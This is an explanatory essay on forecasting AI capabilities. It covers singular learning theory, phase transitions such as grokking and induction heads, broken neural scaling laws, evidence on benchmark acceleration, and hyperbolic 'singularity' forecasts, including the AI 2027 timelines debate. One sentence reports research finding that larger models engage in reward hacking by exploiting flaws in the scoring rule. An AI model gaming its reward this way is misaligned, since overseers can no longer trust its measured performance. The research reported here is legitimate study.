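2. The share of settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the region's best is roughly proportional to ε^λ. The number λ is called the learning coefficient. After n examples, only settings within about 1/n of the best still matter, and their share is about n^(−λ).
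3. Multiplying the two gives e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this product is the region's free energy, F:

F = nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest F has most of the weight. A low λ means that many settings work almost equally well. Suppose that a network has one parameter, w, and its extra loss is w². The settings with loss within 0.0001 of the best then run from −0.01 to 0.01, and λ is 1/2. If the extra loss is w⁴, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, and λ is 1/4. The second case requires less precision in w, so the theory treats it as simpler.

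In this theory, a model is singular when different parameter settings make it compute the same function. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. The term describes the geometry of the parameter space and is unrelated to the finite-time singularities in some formulas for AI progress, where growth becomes infinite.

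The formula can produce a sudden switch. Suppose that a simple solution has L = 0.02 and λ = 5, while an exact one has L = 0 and λ = 50:

| Examples | F of simple solution | F of exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 246 | 461 |
| 22,500 | 500 | 501 |
| 50,000 | 1,054 | 541 |

The simple solution has the lower free energy at first, because its few errors add less to free energy than the exact solution's complexity does. The contribution from errors grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the contribution from complexity grows only with the logarithm of n, so the exact solution has the lower free energy after about n = 22,500. The odds go from nine to one against the exact solution to nine to one in its favour within about 240 examples, or 1% of the total. The switch is sharp for the same reason that boiling is, with examples in place of molecules.

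However, n is the number of examples, while most graphs of phase changes plot training steps. A real network follows one path through the parameter space and can stay in a worse region for a long time, just as very pure water can stay liquid below 0°C. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) also separates the theory's account of the ideal learner from the dynamics of training. In grokking, the number of examples is fixed, and both memorisation and the circular method fit them. If the circular method also has the lower λ, the theory favours it from the start and does not explain why the network takes thousands of epochs to adopt it.

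### Tests of the theory

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tried to use the theory to predict how long networks take to grok. The hypothesis, taken from the chemistry of reaction rates, was that this time depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and the time they took was only loosely related to the change in free energy. In a second test, on 60 even smaller networks, the direction of the relationship depended on how the analysis detected transitions, and Lakkapragada calls that test inconclusive. Estimates of the learning coefficient were more successful, coming close to the theoretical values for one kind of linear network.

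Measures based on the theory have given clearer results in transformers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) measured how parts of a small language model respond to slight changes in the data. As the induction circuit developed, tokens that continue a repeated pattern separated from the others on a map of these responses.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) measured how strongly training on one token affects the prediction of another. In Pythia models, the influence between repeated patterns began to change after as few as 128 steps. In a small model, giving such patterns extra weight during training sped up the formation of induction heads much more when the heads were beginning to form than it did earlier. This shows that the measure can identify a useful moment to intervene, which is a weaker result than using nL + λ log n to predict that moment before training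 starts.

By late 2026 the theory of training was still incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that attention heads may specialise when an initial symmetry between them breaks, but says the link to the stop-and-start learning of simpler networks is not fully established in realistic transformers.

### The Shakespeare model

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, from November 2025, looked for a transition in the text a model generates. The model had 3.6 million parameters and learned to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. The researchers trained it five times and counted a generated word as correct if it appeared in the plays. About 40% of the way through training, the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. The average length of correct words rose from 1.5 characters to 2.5 along an S-curve, but the loss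 showed no sudden change.

They also divided the text into 21-word windows, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. This ratio fell from about 1 to well below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect words, which they interpreted as a new kind of order. But if each word is correct independently with probability p, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect words. The ratios would therefore change in this way whenever a model went from mostly wrong to mostly right, even if it did so gradually.

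This calculation does not predict the brief dip in the ratio at the time of the change, so something more may have happened. But the word counts have the same weakness as other all-or-nothing scores, since one wrong letter usually makes a word incorrect. The study is good evidence of a fairly rapid change in what a model writes, but weaker evidence of a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

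### From training time to model size

These experiments follow networks through training, but forecasters usually want to know what a larger model will do. If developers train every model for the same amount, a sudden change will appear as a jump between model sizes only where the smaller model needs more training than that to reach the change and the larger model needs less.

The point in training when induction heads form apparently does not depend on model size. Aoyama and colleagues found that size was the only factor they tested that did not help predict it, and their formula for the timing held from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. In the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the change was over within about the first 2% of training. A graph of finished models would therefore show about the same benefit from context at every size, except for a jump between one layer and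 two, which is a difference in design.

Grokking shows how a sudden improvement during training can also appear as a sudden difference between networks trained on different amounts of data. Suppose that a network trained on 30% of a table needs 80,000 steps to succeed, and that each percentage point removed increases the number of steps by 45%. A network trained on 28% would need about 168,000 steps. If every run stopped at 100,000 steps, the first network would succeed and the second would probably still be failing. If the number of steps needed depended as steeply on model size, the same cutoff would produce a jump between sizes.

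Even then, the change could be more gradual across sizes than over time. If t is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of parameters, a model must be four times larger to get twice as far through the process in the same amount of training. A change that takes a doubling of training, as the one from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens did, would be spread over a fourfold range of sizes. It could look sudden to developers who train models at tenfold size intervals, even though they would see a gradual change at closer intervals.

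Pan and colleagues (2022), cited by Nanda and colleagues, found that as little as 30% more parameters can lead to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule. We cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the larger model had a new mechanism or a stronger version of an old one.

To infer that a sudden change during training also explains a sudden change with model size, researchers need repeated runs at closely spaced sizes and evidence that the same circuit is responsible for both. The circuit should form earlier in larger models and should not have formed in the smallest models by the end of training. Disabling it should remove the ability. If the change is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, it should also become sharper as the models grow. The strongest evidence would be correctly predicting, from the smaller models alone, the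 size at which the ability appears.

Researchers could do this for an ability that an existing model has, because they could study that model to find the circuit. They would not know which circuit to look for if no model had the ability yet.

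## Extrapolating past a break or a singularity

Without a known mechanism to look for, a forecaster has only past data, and past data always fit more than one curve. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for anything that is either green and first examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that emeralds first examined in 2030 will be blue.

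Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise". (Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has a similar problem, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.) Goodman proposed that we prefer terms with a record of successful predictions, which "green" has and "grue" lacks.

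Power laws and exponentials have a good record too, which is a reason to try them first. But many trends have changed slope, so a change of slope is much more plausible than an emerald changing colour. Forecasters therefore need to know how far two curves can diverge in the future when both fit all the data so far within measurement error.

### A break that gives no warning

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that makes this easy to calculate. With one break, it is

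y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

Here y is a loss or error rate and x is whatever the researchers are scaling up, such as compute or data. Without the last bracket, the equation is an ordinary power law that levels off at a. The bracket adds a break at x = d, where the slope on logarithmic axes becomes steeper by c. A smaller f makes the break sharper.

If c = 0.3 and f = 0.2, the bracket becomes (1 + (x/d)^5)^(−0.06). It multiplies the remaining loss, meaning the part above the floor, by these amounts:

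| Scale, as a multiple of d | Remaining loss, compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.99994% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 25% |

At a tenth of the break's scale, the two curves differ by less than one part in a million, which is too little for any real experiment to detect. At ten times the break's scale, the remaining loss is half of what the old trend predicts. If c is −0.3 instead, progress slows and the remaining loss at that scale is double the prediction. Someone whose largest run is at a tenth of d would see the same data whether progress later speeds up, slows down or stays on the old trend.

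Even with measurements accurate to 0.1%, the break would not show until x reached about 44% of d. A more gradual break shows earlier. With f = 1, the remaining loss is 2.8% below the old trend at a tenth of d, though a slightly different slope or floor could also explain much of that gap.

### Fitting curves that can bend

The formula has six constants with one break, and each further break adds three. Caballero and colleagues point out that with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is no evidence in its favour. They therefore fitted each formula only to the smaller scales and tested its predictions at larger ones, using curves published by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. The broken power law gave the best prediction on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the runners-up.

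Counting wins exaggerates the broken power law's advantage. Lee and colleagues refitted the same formulas as a comparison for their own method. On the image tasks, the broken power law's typical error was 4.1%, against 4.2% for the formula that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had proposed. On 192 other curves from language models, its error was about 10%, the largest of the five formulas they compared. It did much better on curves showing "double descent", where a model's error falls, rises for a while and then falls again. On those curves, the broken power law's error was about 5%, compared with 9% for the next best formula.

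The fitting procedure also matters a lot for a formula as flexible as the broken power law. On ten language tasks from BIG-Bench, its average error was 0.7% in Caballero and colleagues' results and 1.6% in Lee and colleagues' refit. The simpler formulas' errors did not change between the two papers.

Flexible formulas also need more data. GPT-3's developers published scores for eight model sizes, so a forecaster who held out the largest had seven points to fit six constants. Caballero and colleagues found that seven points were enough for some tasks, but that many others would need considerably more because their scores varied too much between training runs.

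In their most revealing experiment, they trained small transformers on four-digit addition, using between 144 and 1,008 examples and averaging more than 1,000 runs at each training-set size. The error fell slowly up to about 415 examples and much faster after that. The formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the number at the break.

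To test whether noise was the obstacle, they generated noiseless data from the fitted formula and tried again. They still needed points up to at least 415 examples. Repeating the smaller runs without limit could therefore bring the requirement down to about the location of the break, but no further. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the largest run. That applies to methods that use only the curve. Someone who knew which circuit to look for might see it forming inside the network before the break, as Nanda and colleagues did with grokking.

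Lee and colleagues tried to put margins of error on such forecasts by training a neural network on 1.6 million artificial curves, many with breaks at random places, to predict the rest of each curve from its beginning. But for curves that only fell, the beginning always included the last break. They reasoned that almost anything could happen at an unseen break, so training the network to allow for one would make its predictions too vague to use. This choice is sensible for planning a training run, but it means that the network's margins of error on a steadily falling curve assume no further break is coming.

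### Has progress sped up since 2024?

The same problem arises when the horizontal axis is time. Ho and colleagues, who built the index that puts benchmarks on one scale, tested how quickly it could reveal a sudden acceleration. They simulated benchmark scores in which progress doubles in speed, fitted two joined straight lines to the leading models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough compared with the first. With realistic noise, they detected the acceleration within two or three months.

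However, the alarm also went off in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just doubled in speed. Even if the test never misses a real doubling, an alarm should raise that estimate only to about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to decide what to investigate, alongside other evidence.

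On the real scores, their method found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. That was just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. It found a break in the same month, with progress rising from about 8 points a year to 15. Two lines did better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra constants. But the 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date from March 2023 to August 2024. The data therefore support some acceleration better than they support any particular size or date.

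A later model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, provides a partial check on the two slopes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, near the end of the data. Extended from there, the old slope predicts a record of about 161 for early September 2026, and the new slope predicts about 166. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month.

METR's time horizons also appear to grow faster after 2024, but the size of the change depends on the method. Kwa and colleagues suggested that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold speed-up. Epoch AI fitted two lines to the horizons and found a 1.4-fold speed-up starting in October 2024. METR's January 2026 update gave three doubling times for the same series: 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. A hundredfold increase takes 3.6 years at the first rate and 1.6 years at the last. In March, METR corrected its method and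 lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, which would somewhat lengthen the 89-day doubling time.

A choice between one line and two leaves out the possibility that progress accelerates all the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, added the next observation and repeated the process. On three of four measures, a single straight line did worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. (For METR's horizons, the straight line was on a logarithmic axis, so it stood for exponential growth.)

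Two separate lines best described those three measures, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. In another Epoch AI analysis of the index, the leading models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If two lines are the right description, the acceleration came from a particular change in method and need not continue or happen again. But several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI did not name a growth rate. It is not yet clear from the data whether there was a single break or whether the acceleration is continuing.

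All three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

### Two measures with the same kink

Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, disputes that the index and the time horizon independently confirm each other. He suspects that the newer benchmarks in the index favour reasoning models, and he thinks METR's tasks could have the same effect.

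Roughly the shortest quarter of METR's tasks are single steps, such as choosing the right file. Most of the others take many steps in a row, so a small improvement on each step greatly improves the chance of success, as it does for long answers that must be entirely correct. Long tasks should therefore separate similar models more sharply than short ones do. Even if ability rose at a constant rate, the measured trend would steepen once models had mastered the single steps and were gaining mainly on the long tasks. Lewis finds that the leading models' scores did start to rise faster around when they passed 25% of the tasks.

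Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Lewis says this fits his explanation, because WeirdML is a single benchmark and does not separate models sharply. Epoch AI suggests instead that developers have not trained their models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. It adds that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

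Lewis's argument makes the agreement between the two measures less informative, but it does not show that progress was steady. A better test would compare old and new models on varied tasks chosen before 2024 that are still difficult. Few such tasks exist, because models have mastered most of the old benchmarks.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

Exponential growth occurs when a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size. If the rate is proportional to the square of its size, the equation is

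dy/dt = k·y²

It follows that 1/y falls by k every year and reaches zero on a definite date, t₀. The solution is the hyperbola of a finite-time singularity:

y = C/(t₀ − t), where C = 1/k

If y starts at 1 and k is 0.05, growth begins at 5% a year. After ten years y has doubled and is growing at 10% a year, and after twenty years it is infinite.

If the rate is proportional to y^(1+ε), y becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive ε, not only when the rate depends on the square of y. But the date is very sensitive to ε. With the same initial growth of 5% a year, it is 20 years away if ε is 1, 200 years away if ε is 0.1, and 2,000 years away if ε is 0.01. A forecaster who is sure that growth feeds on itself still has to measure ε very accurately to predict the date.

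The most famous forecast of this kind is *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, which Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* in 1960. They fitted estimates of the world's population over nearly two thousand years with

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Their explanation was that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming the natural limits on its own growth. The exponent of 0.99 is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola above. It reaches infinity on the date in the title.

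| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The actual population in November 2026 is about 8.3 billion. Yet the formula did rather well for three decades after publication. It predicted too few people in 1975 and 1990, but its 1990 figure was within 6% of the actual population.

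The growth rate would have given a much earlier warning. The formula implies growth of 1.5% a year in 1960 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8% by 1990, as families in more countries had fewer children. Within about a decade of the paper, a larger population no longer meant faster growth, but this took much longer to show in the total. People who use a similar formula for AI should check whether doubling times are still getting shorter, because the level can stay close to the curve for a long time after they stop shortening.

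### Shrinking doubling times

Suppose an AI time horizon takes four months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months. The horizon after t months is its starting value divided by (1 − t/40)^6.58, which is von Foerster's formula with a different exponent.

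The table shows how long a given number of doublings takes if each is 10% shorter than the last, if they all take four months, and if each is 10% longer:

| Doublings | Growth | 10% shorter | Constant | 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8-fold | 10.8 months | 12 months | 13.2 months |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 26 months | 40 months | 64 months |
| 20 | About a million-fold | 35 months | 80 months | 229 months |
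| Infinitely many | Infinite | 40 months | Never | Never |

After three doublings, the dates predicted under the different assumptions differ by little more than a month either way, which is less than the usual uncertainty in a horizon's date, but after ten doublings they differ by years.

A well-known forecast of when AI would outperform the best human programmers used this kind of curve. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic led the forecast, which accompanied *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. One of its methods extended METR's time horizons and gave a large share of the probability to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last.

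They had three reasons. An AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which doubling at a constant rate would never reach. Going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may also require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. And the doublings since 2024 seemed faster than the earlier ones.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the physicist who writes as titotal, argues that the present horizon hardly affects this model's forecast. In the example above, a system that starts at one hour needs 22 months to reach tasks of one working month (167 hours), and a system that starts at one second needs 35. Starting with a horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore delays the result by only 13 months, whereas the delay would be 47 months if every doubling took four months. Titotal also argued that the curves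 matched METR's earlier data badly and that the modellers had given too little justification for them.

We can check the second point roughly with the endpoints. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is about 13 doublings in 81 months. If the next doubling takes four months and each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, those 13 doublings would have taken 119 months instead of 81. A reduction of about 5.5% per doubling would fit, and it would make the horizon infinite around the end of 2031. But doublings of seven months until 2024 and four months afterwards fit nearly as well, giving 14 doublings instead of 13, and that curve never becomes infinite. This is an example of Goodman's riddle of induction, in which the same data support conflicting predictions.

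Lifland replied that titotal had found real errors, and he revised the model, but he still thought shrinking doubling times were plausible. In December 2025 the group behind *AI 2027* released a new model that put full automation of programming about three years later than the old one had. The group said this was mainly because it now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

The argument from infinite horizons shows that if AI ever matches people on tasks of every length, the horizon has to leave any exponential curve at some point. It doesn't show that this has already begun, or that each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last. The argument about skills is harder to assess because it concerns month-long tasks that METR has barely begun to measure.

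### Why extrapolate at all?

If any data fit many curves, a forecaster needs to know how often trends break. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, looked for jumps in nearly forty historical trends in technology, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. By 2020 it had found ten clear jumps of more than a century. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and the steamship *Great Eastern*, which was far larger than any earlier ship.

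Huge jumps are rare in any particular year, since there were only ten in so many long histories. The true rate is probably even lower, because the researchers often chose a trend after someone had suggested that it contained a jump. But ten cases are enough to show that such jumps happen.

The survey measures jumps in years of progress, which makes it hard to apply to AI. If time horizons double every four months, a ten-year jump would be 30 doublings, or about a billion-fold increase, and even very sudden progress in AI would fall short of that. A one-year jump would still multiply the horizon by eight, so a system that can do a day's work could then do more than a week's. The survey is good evidence against expecting a century of progress at once, but it provides little evidence about one-year jumps.

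Extrapolation has also held up fairly well when trends in AI did bend. Ho and colleagues tested a straight-line extrapolation of their index from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, which they chose as the worst possible moment. The line underestimated the next year's models only slightly. But errors of this kind grow. If the slope rises from 8 to 15 points a year, a forecaster who misses the break is about 7 points too low after one year and 21 after three. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, the forecast horizon is then too short by a factor of 2.6 after one year and 18 after three.

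People who rely on judgement have often done worse. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned skilled forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records in other fields gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores.

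These failures show that judgement was too cautious, but they don't prove that a trend line would have been right. MATH had so few earlier scores that there was hardly a trend to extend. David Owen of Epoch AI tested extrapolation directly in 2024 and found that, across a tenfold increase in compute, it missed the average score on a large set of tasks by about 6 percentage points and the score on a typical single task by about 18. A trend line is therefore a good starting point for predicting broad averages over short distances, but it is much less reliable for one skill or a decade ahead. Moore's law held for decades, but the chip industry kept increasing its effort to make that happen.

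### Including a break in the forecast

The interval around a fitted line usually covers only noise in the data and is calculated as if the trend will continue. To include a possible break, forecasters have to estimate how likely one is. METR's series covers about seven years and contains one apparent break. If breaks occur at random at that rate, the chance of no break in the next 40 months is 62%.

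The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed another method. If nothing suggests that a trend is near its beginning or end, the chance that it lasts at least m more years after lasting n is n/(n + m). The current doubling time has held for nearly three years, so its chance of lasting another 40 months is about 45%. Both methods are crude. A single break in seven years is statistically compatible with anything from one every 15 months to one every few centuries.

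Suppose the forecaster settles on even odds. The target is ten doublings away, at four months each, and any break comes halfway and is equally likely to double or halve the speed:

| Case | Probability | Time to target |
|---|---|---|
| Break, progress twice as fast | 25% | 30 months |
| No break | 50% | 40 months |
| Break, progress half as fast | 25% | 60 months |

The central estimate is still 40 months, but an 80% interval must now run from 30 to 60 months, even if the forecaster has measured the present doubling time precisely. The interval extends further above 40 than below it because halving the speed adds more time than doubling it saves. A real forecast would allow breaks at any time and of any size, which widens the interval even more. It should also assign some probability to "never", because the trend could stop altogether.

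One of the cases can be a curve that becomes infinite, which adds some chance of early dates, such as finishing these ten doublings in 26 months. The infinite value is best read as a sign that the formula stops applying sometime before the curve reaches it.

New data should change the odds between the cases, but slowly at first. Suppose the forecaster can date a given horizon to within about two months. If the next three doublings take 10.8 months, that favours doubling times that shrink by 10% each time over constant ones by only 1.2 to 1. If the next five take 16.4 months, the ratio is about 5 to 1. By then, the formula that becomes infinite after 40 months is less than two years from that point.
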